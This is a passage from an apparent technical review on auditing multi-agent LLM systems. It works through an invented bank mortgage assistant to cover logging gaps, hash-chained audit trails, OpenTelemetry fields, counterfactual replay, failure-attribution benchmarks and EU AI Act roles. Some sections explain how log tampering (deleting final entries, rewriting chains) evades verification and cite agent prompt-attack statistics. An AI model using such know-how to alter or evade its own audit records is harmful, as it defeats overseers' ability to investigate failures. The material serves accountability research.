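These metrics also compare the log with what really happened, which an investigator usually does not know. Suppose the small model was overloaded during step 7 and the gateway repeated the call on an older model. There would be five phases instead of four and LPC would fall to 0.4, but the log would look the same. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that LPC cannot distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded, and suggest that software may have to mark the start and end of each phase. Without such markers, the metrics are better suited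 to tests, in which engineers know what the system did, than to investigating a real complaint.

### Rules that a record cannot decide

Nian and colleagues limit policy checkability to structural policies, which are rules that a program can check against recorded fields. "Tool X requires prior user approval" is a structural policy, but "Advice must suit the customer" is not, because no recorded field shows whether it was followed. Checking a record against a structural policy gives one of three results: comply, violate, or undecidable (⊥).

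Suppose the bank has four rules for its assistant, and the log gives a temperature of 0.3 for step 8.

| Rule | What the record must contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' answers use a temperature of 0.5 or less | Sampling settings for step 8 | Comply |
| Only models that the bank has tested contribute to an answer | Served model for steps 6, 7 and 8 | ⊥ |
| Every template version in use has the bank's approval | Template version and approver | ⊥ |
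| The assistant checks the customer's contract before advising on repayment | All documents and tools used before step 8 | ⊥ |

The record decides one rule in four, so SPDR is 0.25.

The software did not save one field, the model that served each call, so the bank cannot show that it followed its rule about tested models for this customer or for anyone else who used the assistant. The bank has tested the large and the small model, and the log shows that the software requested the small one. But the gateway may have sent any of the calls to an older model that the bank never tested.

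Nian and colleagues state as a proposition that a rule is undecidable if it requires a field that the log lacks for every step whose records could help to decide it.

The proof takes two lines. To decide π, an auditor needs all the required fields, so *F*(π) must be a subset of the union of the sets *R*(*s*). The missing field belongs to *F*(π) but to none of those sets, so the condition fails. Adding more entries in the same format would not change this. Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep, but in practice it means that an integrator should write down its rules before it designs its log.

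A log must include the relevant field for every step that could matter, not just for some of them. For the rule about the customer's contract, the incomplete log has a field for documents, and its entry for step 4 shows only the rate table. But either agent could have opened the contract in step 6 or 7, and the log has no entries for those steps.

Evidence on how often real systems have such gaps is indirect. Nian and colleagues report 617 findings from a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The scan measured security rather than auditability, as they acknowledge. They argue that a system with unchecked inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. This is plausible, but the number of such flaws in a project doesn't establish how completely it logs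 its steps.

The raw count may also include many false alarms. A later version of the same scanner reported 680 findings in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and automatic sorting set aside 615 of them as probable false alarms. Nian and colleagues have not yet measured all five conditions on one working system, so their evidence does not show what score a typical bank's assistant would get.

### Who approved the instructions

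In Nian and colleagues' scheme, a chain of responsibility runs from the component that carried out a step back to whoever started the request. For the calculation in step 7, the three links are the sub-agent, the lead agent and the customer. If the log contained the sub-agent's work but not the agent that requested it, an investigator would recover only one of the three links. The step would count as a failure under AC and as 1 under ACD.

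Even the full chain omits the employee who wrote the template, the manager who approved it and the engineer who set the routing rules, because it only records who called whom. When several components jointly cause an outcome, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a network of influences, which could include the classifier and the router. The decisions behind their settings would still need a separate record.

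*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes such a record, an audit trail that puts technical events and human decisions into one chronological file. One of its scenarios is close to the mortgage example. A customer follows guidance from a bank's new assistant, BankGPT, and later learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage does not suit her income and risk profile. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, template and settings were live on the day BankGPT advised her, and who had approved them. According to the paper, many organisations have this information scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and emails.

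Software writes the technical entries in the trail, for example when a fine-tuning run ends, a model goes live or someone changes a prompt template. People write three other kinds of entry:

- Approval: someone authorises a dataset, a model version or a wider release.
- RiskWaiver: someone permits a departure from a standard control, for a limited time or scope.
- Attestation: someone states, for example, that an evaluation is complete. This has nothing to do with hardware attestation.

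Each of these entries records the person who owns the decision, the reason for it, the systems it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents. All entries share a few core fields, including the time, the actor, the type of event and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment.

An invented extract for the mortgage assistant shows what this adds:

| Date | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
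| 2 March | Approval | The bank's head of digital lending approves version 14 of the "interest rates" template, which includes a contract check |
| 9 March | RiskWaiver | The software company's product manager permits the template to run without the check until 30 June, because the contract database is slow |
| 10 March | ServingConfigChanged | Version 15 goes live without the check |

If the customer asked her question in May, an investigator could now see that someone removed the check deliberately, and when and why they did so. The extract also contains no approval from the bank for version 15, so the investigator can establish that the bank's rule about templates was violated, which was impossible with the incomplete log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that particular sectors could build such requirements into the format, for instance by requiring an approval before any deployment.

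The trail is also meant to work between companies that will not share their logs. The software company could give the bank a signed pointer containing the address of a log entry and a few harmless fields, such as a model version and a hash, without revealing its routing rules. An auditor who later gained access to the software company's log could check that the entry existed and matched the pointer. The bank would know that there was evidence beyond the accountability horizon, though the horizon would remain.

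Nian and colleagues object that Ojewale and colleagues' trail follows a model from training to monitoring but leaves out what a running agent does: tool calls, delegation to sub-agents, retries and fallbacks. That is slightly unfair, because the trail also includes events for individual requests and for safety filters that block something. But the trial software records only the outline of a request, such as hashes of the question and answer and the time taken. In the mortgage example, the trail would show who removed the contract check, but not that the lead agent told the sub-agent to assume no early repayment charge.

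Ojewale and colleagues leave systems with many components to future work, and they warn that a sequence of events does not prove that one caused another. An orchestration layer should probably keep both a trace and a deployment record, and link them. If every trace entry includes the template version and the deployment identifier, an investigator can go from a sentence in a prompt to the person who approved it.

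### Making alterations detectable

The company that keeps a log is often the one that would be blamed for what is in it. Nian and colleagues therefore rank records by how well they resist alteration. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. A level 1 record is append-only, meaning the storage system accepts new entries but lets no one delete or reorder old ones. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any of this protection.

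In a hash chain, each entry contains a hash that depends on the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, calculates it like this, where SHA-256 is a standard hash function:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, contentᵢ)

Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed word in place of the previous entry's hash, as in Ojewale and colleagues' software.

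| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Template "interest rates", version 15 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Served model: small | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | Instruction to sub-agent: assume no early repayment charge | b940 | 2fa8 |

Suppose an employee changes "small" to "large" in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates the entry's hash gets a different value, say 51d3, instead of the stored b940. If the employee also replaces the stored hash with 51d3, the auditor can still detect the change because entry 3 contains b940 as the previous hash.

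The employee could instead delete entry 3, the most embarrassing one. Entries 1 and 2 would still match. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has shortened the log, but a test in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) contradicts this for entries at the end. In that test, verification detected changes to an entry's model, time or tool at that entry, but missed deletions from the end because the log did not record how long it should be. That log was signed as well as chained, so it would rank at the top of Nian and colleagues' scale.

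Someone with full control of the storage can also rewrite the whole chain, since anyone can calculate a hash. Signatures prevent this if the person lacks the signing key, but a company that holds its own key can sign the new version. Song's objection to signed receipts, that the party under suspicion signs them, applies here too. According to *aiAuthZ*, a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing the chain with an external anchor, a copy of the latest hash kept where the operator cannot change it. For example, the software company could send the bank its latest hash and the number of entries every night. The bank could then detect any later change to that day's log, even if it had never read the log.

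None of these methods checks whether an entry was true when it was written. If the software records the requested model in the served-model field, the chain will preserve the mistake. Signing an old log does not help much either, because the signature cannot reveal changes made before signing.

### The cost of keeping records

Nian and colleagues cite a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds as evidence that auditing is practical. The figure comes from Aegis, a tool that members of the same group built to intercept an agent's tool calls. Before a call runs, Aegis extracts its text, scans it for signs of risk and applies the organisation's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. Few users would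 notice this delay, since a model call typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds.

Most of that time probably goes on inspection, not on record-keeping. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* attributes the 8.3 milliseconds to scanning before execution and reports that plain logging adds little. Other prototypes fit this explanation:

- *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) measured a median of about 48 microseconds per event for its full set of protections, and 512 bytes of storage. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the software periodically seals a batch and prepares an entry for a public blockchain.
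- *Proof of Execution* (2026) measured about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. Sealing the record took 0.8 of this, and deciding whether to permit the action took 1.1.

The tools' developers reported all these figures, which measure speed, and speed is not the main obstacle for an orchestration layer. Aegis records the component that made a call but only part of the chain behind it, so its 8.3 milliseconds do not include the time needed to meet all five conditions. A prompt of several pages is far too long to fit in 512 bytes, so an integrator also needs storage for the text.

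The mortgage assistant's prompts also contain customers' savings, debts and contract terms, which privacy rules may require the bank to delete after a time. Deleting entries would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating each entry's hash from a digest of the content instead of the stored text. When the retention period ends, the software wipes the encrypted text and adds an entry recording the deletion, and the chain can still be verified.

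An investigator can then prove that a prompt existed and test whether a surviving copy is genuine, but cannot read the original. The investigator can again no longer determine whether rules that depend on the wording were followed. A bank that wipes prompts after 90 days could not fully investigate a complaint that arrived after six months. Nian and colleagues recognise the conflict but do not resolve it. Later analysis of the answer can sometimes identify which agent wrote which part, but it cannot restore a field that left no trace.

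### What OpenTelemetry records

Many integrators use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for software monitoring data. An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a model call, and when it started and ended. The project's conventions for generative AI set the field names so that different tools can read the same trace.

According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a blog post from the gateway company TrueFoundry, the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they still had the status "Development" and no official release. By then they covered retrieval, memory, planning, tool use and whole agent runs, as well as single model calls. In principle they could represent steps 4, 6, 7 and 8 of the mortgage example, but a span appears only if the software that carries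 out the step creates one.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each field a requirement level. The table shows the levels in an April 2026 version.

| Information | Requirement level |
|---|---|
| Type of operation, provider | Required |
| Requested model | Required if available |
| Served model | Recommended |
| Sampling settings | Recommended |
| System instructions, messages, answers | Opt-in |
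| Retrieved documents | Opt-in |
| Tool arguments and results | Opt-in |

By default, software that follows the OpenTelemetry conventions does not record instructions, inputs or outputs. OpenTelemetry's reasons are the size and sensitivity of the text, which are good reasons for a tool that sends monitoring data to many employees' dashboards. With these defaults, however, the mortgage assistant's trace would contain model names, token counts and times, but none of the text that passed the false assumption from the rate table to the sub-agent.

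For live products, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace. This suits an audit well because an investigator can read customers' prompts without opening them to engineers who do not need them. In the April version, a common format for those references had been planned but not finished. The field for retrieved documents is only required to contain an identifier and a relevance score, so even with it switched on, an investigator would also need the text of that version of the rate table.

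OpenTelemetry's treatment of model names could mislead an auditor. OpenTelemetry recommends but does not require recording the model that served a call, and its suggested name for the call's span includes the requested model instead. If Claude Fable 5 declined a request and Opus 4.8 answered it, a dashboard that lists spans by name could show the call under Fable 5. *Inside the LLM Call*, an OpenTelemetry introduction from May 2026, describes the field for the requested model as "the model used".

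Other fields from the mortgage log have no counterpart. As of late November 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for a prompt's name, an agent's version and a workflow's name, but none for a prompt's hash, a router's scores, the reason for a fallback or the person who approved a change. The separate repository may have gained fields that the list lacks. Integrators can add their own fields, but if the software company and the bank each do so, an investigator will first have to work out whether "router_reason" in one log means the same as "model_choice" in the other.

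## Can an investigator trace a failure to the component that caused it?

If the software company had kept every field in the mortgage log, an investigator could find the wrong label, the template without a contract check, the note under the rate table and the small model's instruction to assume no charge. But the investigator could not tell from the log which of these caused the wrong answer. The same template, note and model may also have served hundreds of customers who got correct answers.

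Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. In their own analysis of 9,199 runs in which attacks on agents succeeded, the malicious content arrived in a response from an outside service 84.9% of the time. This makes such responses look like the most dangerous route, but the figure mostly reflects the test's design, because 84.6% of the tasks they analysed were built to deliver the content that way.

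An investigator can do three things with a log:

- Reconstruction: read the records to establish what happened, without running anything.
- Exact replay: run the same components on the recorded inputs and check that the output is the same.
- Counterfactual replay: change one component, hold the rest fixed, run the system again and compare the results.

Only counterfactual replay tests whether a component made a difference. It depends on reconstruction, because an investigator must know what the other components were to hold them fixed.

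### A counterfactual replay of the mortgage answer

In this invented test, an answer counts as wrong if it advises the customer to repay all £60,000 now without mentioning a charge. The investigator restores the recorded question, template and rate table, then runs steps 6 to 8 again, 200 times for each version of the system.

| Change | Wrong answers in 200 runs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 60% |
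| "Early repayment" template | 8 | 4% |
| Large model as lead agent | 12 | 6% |
| Rate table without the note | 6 | 3% |
| Large model as sub-agent | 118 | 59% |

The first row is the control. The unchanged system gets the answer right 40% of the time, so an investigator who changed the template, ran the system once and got a correct answer would have learned little. With 200 runs, chance alone can move a 60% failure rate by about 7 percentage points either way, so the 59% failure rate in the last row is no evidence that the sub-agent's model mattered. That makes sense, because the sub-agent correctly did the sum it was given.

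The result also depends on what the investigator holds fixed. If they corrected the label in step 2 and let the later steps run normally, the template would change, and perhaps the documents and the model too. This would measure the full effect of the wrong label, which is useful to whoever maintains the classifier, but it would not show which of the later changes helped.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a problem with restarting a run at different steps to find the one that caused a failure. Restarting at an early step also makes every later random choice again. If the investigator restarted the mortgage run at step 2 and changed nothing, 40% of the answers would be right, even if the classifier chose the same wrong label every time. Step 2 would seem to matter only because the lead agent got another chance at step 6. Shah instead looks for the latest step at which a fresh attempt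 still changes the outcome. Suppose that restarting at step 6 gives 60% wrong answers, but restarting at step 7, with the false assumption already in the sub-agent's prompt, gives 98%. In that case, the error became nearly certain at step 6. Shah has tested the method only on artificial examples with known causes.

Investigators can alter what an agent has read as well as swap components. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four kinds of change, which would look like this in the mortgage case:

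- Repair the error: delete "assume no early repayment charge" from the sub-agent's prompt.
- Change the source: keep those words but present them as a retrieved document instead of an instruction.
- Substitute neutral text: replace the note under the rate table with harmless text of the same length.
- Insert an error: add the note to a run that had gone well.

In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models explicitly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when only the label for who had made it was changed.

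### When two causes work only together

In the first table, changing either the template or the lead agent's model prevents nearly all the errors. The investigator therefore tests both changes together, leaving the note in place.

| | "Interest rates" template | "Early repayment" template |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 4% |
| Large model | 6% | 2% |

The error is common only when the small model uses the template without a contract check. The large model usually detects the problem without an instruction to check, and the small model usually avoids the error when the template includes that instruction.

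Measuring each cause separately and adding the results gives the wrong total. Changing to both a better template and a better model removes 58 percentage points of error. Starting from what happened, the better template alone removes 56 points and the better model alone removes 54. These add up to 110 because most of the error is counted twice. Starting from the safest combination, the worse template alone adds 4 points and the worse model alone adds 2. These add up to only 6 because most of the error appears only when the two are combined.

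Shah divides the effect using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each component's contribution over every possible order of the changes. The template adds 4 points if it changes first and 56 if it changes second, so its share is 30. The model adds 2 points if it changes first and 54 if it changes second, so its share is 28. The shares add up to the correct total of 58.

However, these shares do not measure fault. A court might care whether the software company could have foreseen the problem and whether rewriting the template would have cost less than using the large model, but the Shapley value accounts for neither. The shares also depend on which components the investigator includes. Adding the note as a third cause would change the other two shares and raise the number of combinations from four to eight. Ten components would give 1,024 combinations and require 204,800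 runs at 200 per combination, so Shah's software estimates the shares from a random sample of orders.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate and depends on the temperature setting. But the same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token and the answer should not vary.

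According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the main reason the same prompt can produce different answers is a combination of rounding and batching. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers also process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the tiny differences that result can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

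Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight wrote "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the first version of the fix slowed a job from 26 seconds to 55, and an improved version took 42.

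LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, soon built on this work. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the type and number of GPUs can change a model's output, as well as batch size. Storing numbers with 32 bits almost eliminated the variation, while BF16, a common 16-bit format, left a lot of it. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a fix for differences that arise when a server splits a model across a different number of GPUs. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explores whether further training can make a model less sensitive to batching, which suggests that the problem persists in ordinary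 use.

Most of these remedies require control of the server. The software company behind the mortgage assistant rents its models, so it probably could not apply them. It could still compare error rates over many runs, which does not require answers to repeat exactly.

The software around a model can also make a replay inaccurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. They restored each state five times. The five replays always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator. Once they saved that too, every replay matched the original. An investigator should compare a replay with the original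 record, because replays can agree with one another and still differ from what happened. The differences never changed the final score in this test, so checking only whether the task succeeded would have missed them.

A more serious problem arises if the developer withdraws the small model before the customer complains, because the investigator can then fill in only the large model's row in the table of combinations. Testing the small model's successor would show only how the current system behaves. For an open-weight model, the software company can keep its own copy of the weights and the software that ran them. For a proprietary model, the company depends on the developer to keep the weights and run the test. If the developer doesn't, the company can only run tests on known complaints before the withdrawal date and save the results.

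### Automated failure attribution

The first replay table took 1,000 runs for one complaint. Another model could save a lot of work if it could read the log and identify the likely cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test whether models can do this. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each failure, human experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

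The experts read logs, without replaying the runs, to judge which agent and which step caused each failure. This took them 84 hours, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels. In the researchers' 2025 tests, the best accuracy models reached was 53.5% in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

Later benchmarks give models more information or use failures with a known cause. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with everything each agent had received, including its prompts, whereas the Who&When logs mostly contain what agents wrote. With full records, the best method that did not rerun anything identified the agent responsible in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Letting the method rerun parts of the system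 raised step accuracy to 33.3%, so complete logging helped more in this test than rerunning the system.

Chen and colleagues also define the decisive step differently from Who&When. If a later agent has the job of catching mistakes and misses one, they blame that agent. Suppose a checking agent had approved the mortgage answer. The lead agent would be responsible under the Who&When definition, for making the false assumption, but the checking agent would be responsible under Chen and colleagues' definition, for missing it. This disagreement is about what people expect of a checker, so better software would not settle it.

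*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores on Who&When. Its method maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces backwards and forwards from suspicious steps. In one failure, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, another agent overlooked a film in it, and the final answer gave five films instead of six. DeFA correctly identified the misreading, rather than the final count, as the cause. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained specifically for this task and tested on the TracerTraj benchmark. The table compares the best results, although scores on different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

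| Method | Benchmark | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 2025 methods | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, text subset | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The high score in the last row is due more to the benchmark than to the method. Who&When Pro inserts one known error into each run, and such errors seem easier to find. When the same underlying model was shown the whole log and simply asked what caused the failure, it found the right step 69.7% of the time on Who&When Pro, but only 17.9% on Who&When.

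Better general models have not solved the problem either. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified the decisive step in 45% of failed runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored 45% to 50% in repeated tests. A tool this accurate can still narrow an investigator's search. On Who&When, DeFA came within three steps of the decisive one 71.7% of the time.

A high score can also come from a pattern in the labels. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Most of those failures were omissions, in which a customer service agent stopped before finishing. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. For the rest, the label marked the point where the agent stopped. Several published methods clearly beat such rules on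 other data, so their scores are not just an artefact. But there may be no good answer to which step caused a failure when the agent failed to do something it could have done at many points.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether a diagnosis leads to a repair, which avoids the need for labels. A model reads a failed run from a simulated online shop and replaces one action. The researchers restore the shop to its exact state before that action and let the original agent continue five times. The score is the success rate of these runs minus that of a control in which the agent's own action stays in place. The control matters because agents that restarted at a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time without any correction.

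Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most of 13 models, by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. In one run, an agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one in the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, and successes fell from three to none.

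Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful repair can be made somewhere other than where the error began. A final check in step 8 might have corrected the mortgage answer, even though the false assumption entered in step 6. Finding a repair that works is enough for an engineer who wants to prevent the next error, but not for an investigator who has to decide which organisation caused this one.

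### Recovering authorship without a log

Sometimes only the answer survives, for example because someone pasted it into an email and nobody kept the log. Nian and colleagues argue in *Auditable Agents* that an auditor can still recover part of the chain of responsibility. They cite experiments with signals hidden in the text, reported in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

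Each agent has a secret key. As the agent writes, software uses the key to shift the probabilities of its tokens slightly. These shifts had no significant effect on accuracy in two sets of mathematics problems. An auditor who has all the keys moves a 64-token window along the finished text, scores how well each key fits, and divides the text into passages where the best-fitting key changes. The auditor then assigns each passage to the agent whose key fits it best.

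The original paper measures both authorship (which agent wrote each token) and blame (which agent caused a failure), which are easy to confuse in the later summary. For blame, the researchers removed the agents' names from Who&When transcripts, used the signals to restore the names, and asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to identify the agent that caused the failure.

| Measure | Names present | Names removed |
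|---|---|---|
| Authorship, with signals | Not tested | 81.8–86.7% |
| Blame, with signals | 33.1–54.2% | 21.5–24.5% |
| Blame, without signals | 35.2–54.3% | 0–4.2% |

The 21.5% to 24.5% that *Auditable Agents* describes as "agent-level attribution" comes from a harder task than the authorship test, and the small model often failed that task even with the names in place. The authorship test never used names, but because the paper gives the two sets of figures close together, a reader could wrongly conclude that removing names cuts authorship accuracy from over 80% to under 25%. The signals helped a great deal compared with having none, but an auditor relying on them would still have blamed the wrong agent, or none, in about three quarters of cases.

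The method works only if someone sets it up in advance and can adjust each agent's token probabilities. An integrator often cannot adjust them in a model it rents. Editing also weakens the signals. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered the accuracy of identifying authorship by more than 5 percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signals.

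In the mortgage assistant, the lead agent wrote the whole answer, including the £800 that the sub-agent had calculated, so an auditor would correctly attribute every word to the lead agent. But the signals could not reveal the template, the note under the rate table or the instruction to the sub-agent, because none of that text appeared in the answer.

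## Who answers for the system under EU law?

A replay can show that a template and a small model together caused the mortgage error, but not which company is legally responsible. The EU's AI Act assigns companies duties according to their role, and public authorities enforce those duties. The revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation from the makers of defective products, including software.

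Suppose the bank in the example, which lends in pounds, also offers the assistant to customers in Ireland. The AI Act would then apply even to companies outside the EU. According to the law firm Cooley, the Act covers companies that place AI on the EU market or whose AI output is used there.

### The roles in the AI Act

The Act distinguishes models from systems. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The mortgage assistant is a system built from two models, and its orchestration layer is one of the components that make it a system.

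A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The parties to the mortgage answer would probably have these roles:

| Party | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of general-purpose models | It sells both models under its own name |
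| Cloud platform | Supplier to the system's provider | It hosts the models but does not present them as its own |
| Software company | Provider of an AI system | It developed the assistant and sells it |
| Bank | Deployer | It uses the assistant to serve its customers |
| Customer | None | Her use is personal |

The bank's role is the least certain, because the bank would itself meet the definition of a provider if it had commissioned the assistant and launched it under its own name.

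The two agents have no legal role, since only people and organisations can have one. The Commission does not treat AI agents as a separate category and considers the definitions of systems and models sufficient to cover them. The lead agent's instruction to the sub-agent to assume no early repayment charge was therefore, in law, part of how the software company's system worked.

Since August 2025, model developers have had to give integrators documentation about what their models can and cannot do. Developers of the most capable models also report their system prompts to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, if they signed the Commission's code of practice. According to Cooley, the AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most others and remain the lead supervisors for financial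 institutions regardless of who developed the model.

### Can prompts or routing make an integrator a model provider?

Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. As a rough indicator, a modification counts if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, is more than a third of the original model's.

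Suppose the developer trained the large model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so that the threshold is 10²⁵. If the software company trained the model further on its own mortgage conversations with 10²⁰ operations, it would fall short of the threshold by a factor of 100,000. Writing a template or routing a request involves no training, so neither makes the software company a model provider on this test.

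Under the same guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, an integrator that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider. A gateway could put an integrator in that position by adding a fallback model whose licence no one has read.

Compute is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed, because a single added instruction can alter a model's answers considerably without any training, as it did in the medical tests described earlier. The AI Act instead covers such changes at the system level, but most of its system-level duties apply only to high-risk systems.

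### Is the mortgage assistant high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. For a bank, the main one is assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes among its examples a score that supports a mortgage decision. It excludes systems that help applicants with a form, even if they explain how an answer might affect the chance of approval, as long as they take no part in the formal assessment.

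The customer asked about repaying a mortgage she already had, so on these examples the assistant is not high-risk, and neither Article 25 nor the logging duties would apply to it. The software company would still have to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, a duty that has applied to new chatbots since 2 August 2026. That duty does not require the company to name the model or reveal its instructions.

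To see how the stricter rules work, suppose the software company sells a "lending version" that also scores applicants for new mortgages. According to the law firm William Fry, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is. Moving the scoring into a separate sub-agent would not avoid this, because the Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat several AI systems, including agents that act together, as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A separable clerical function could stay outside the stricter rules, but a classifier that picks the template for a credit assessment probably could not, because its choice affects the result.

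Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. The Commission would also treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule those uses out.

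The European Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described the guidelines as a draft in September. The consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026, and they would not bind a court even in final form.

### How Article 25 moves the provider's duties

The provider of a high-risk system carries most of the duties, including a conformity assessment, which is a check before launch that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 25 determines when someone else takes over that role. The EU amended it through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, another party becomes the provider in three situations:

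- Rebranding: it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- Substantial modification: it substantially changes a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- New purpose: it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

If the bank put its logo on the lending version, it would become the provider unless its contract left the provider's duties with the software company.

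Modification is harder to judge. A change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) proposes that official guidance list the kinds of change that could qualify, including new tools, agent software and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". A paragraph from the bank about politeness would be very unlikely to qualify. But if the bank told the assistant to treat spelling mistakes as a sign of unreliability, the scores could become less accurate or less fair, and the bank might become the provider. A few lines of text could therefore make a company the provider of a high-risk system, although they can never make it the provider of a model under the compute test.

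Once the role has moved, the first provider no longer counts as the provider of that system but must help the new one. The amendment lists what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Before this text came out, Schnurr objected that the extent of the help was undefined, and the list partly answers him. If the developer knew that its small model tended to overlook notes under tables, it would have to pass that on. The list does not mention logs, baseline instructions or notice of later updates, although "necessary information" might cover them. Article 25 also protects trade secrets, which gives a developer an argument for withholding its hidden prompt.

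A first provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr asks what form this statement must take and whether the provider also needs technical measures to back it up, but the amended text does not cover either point.

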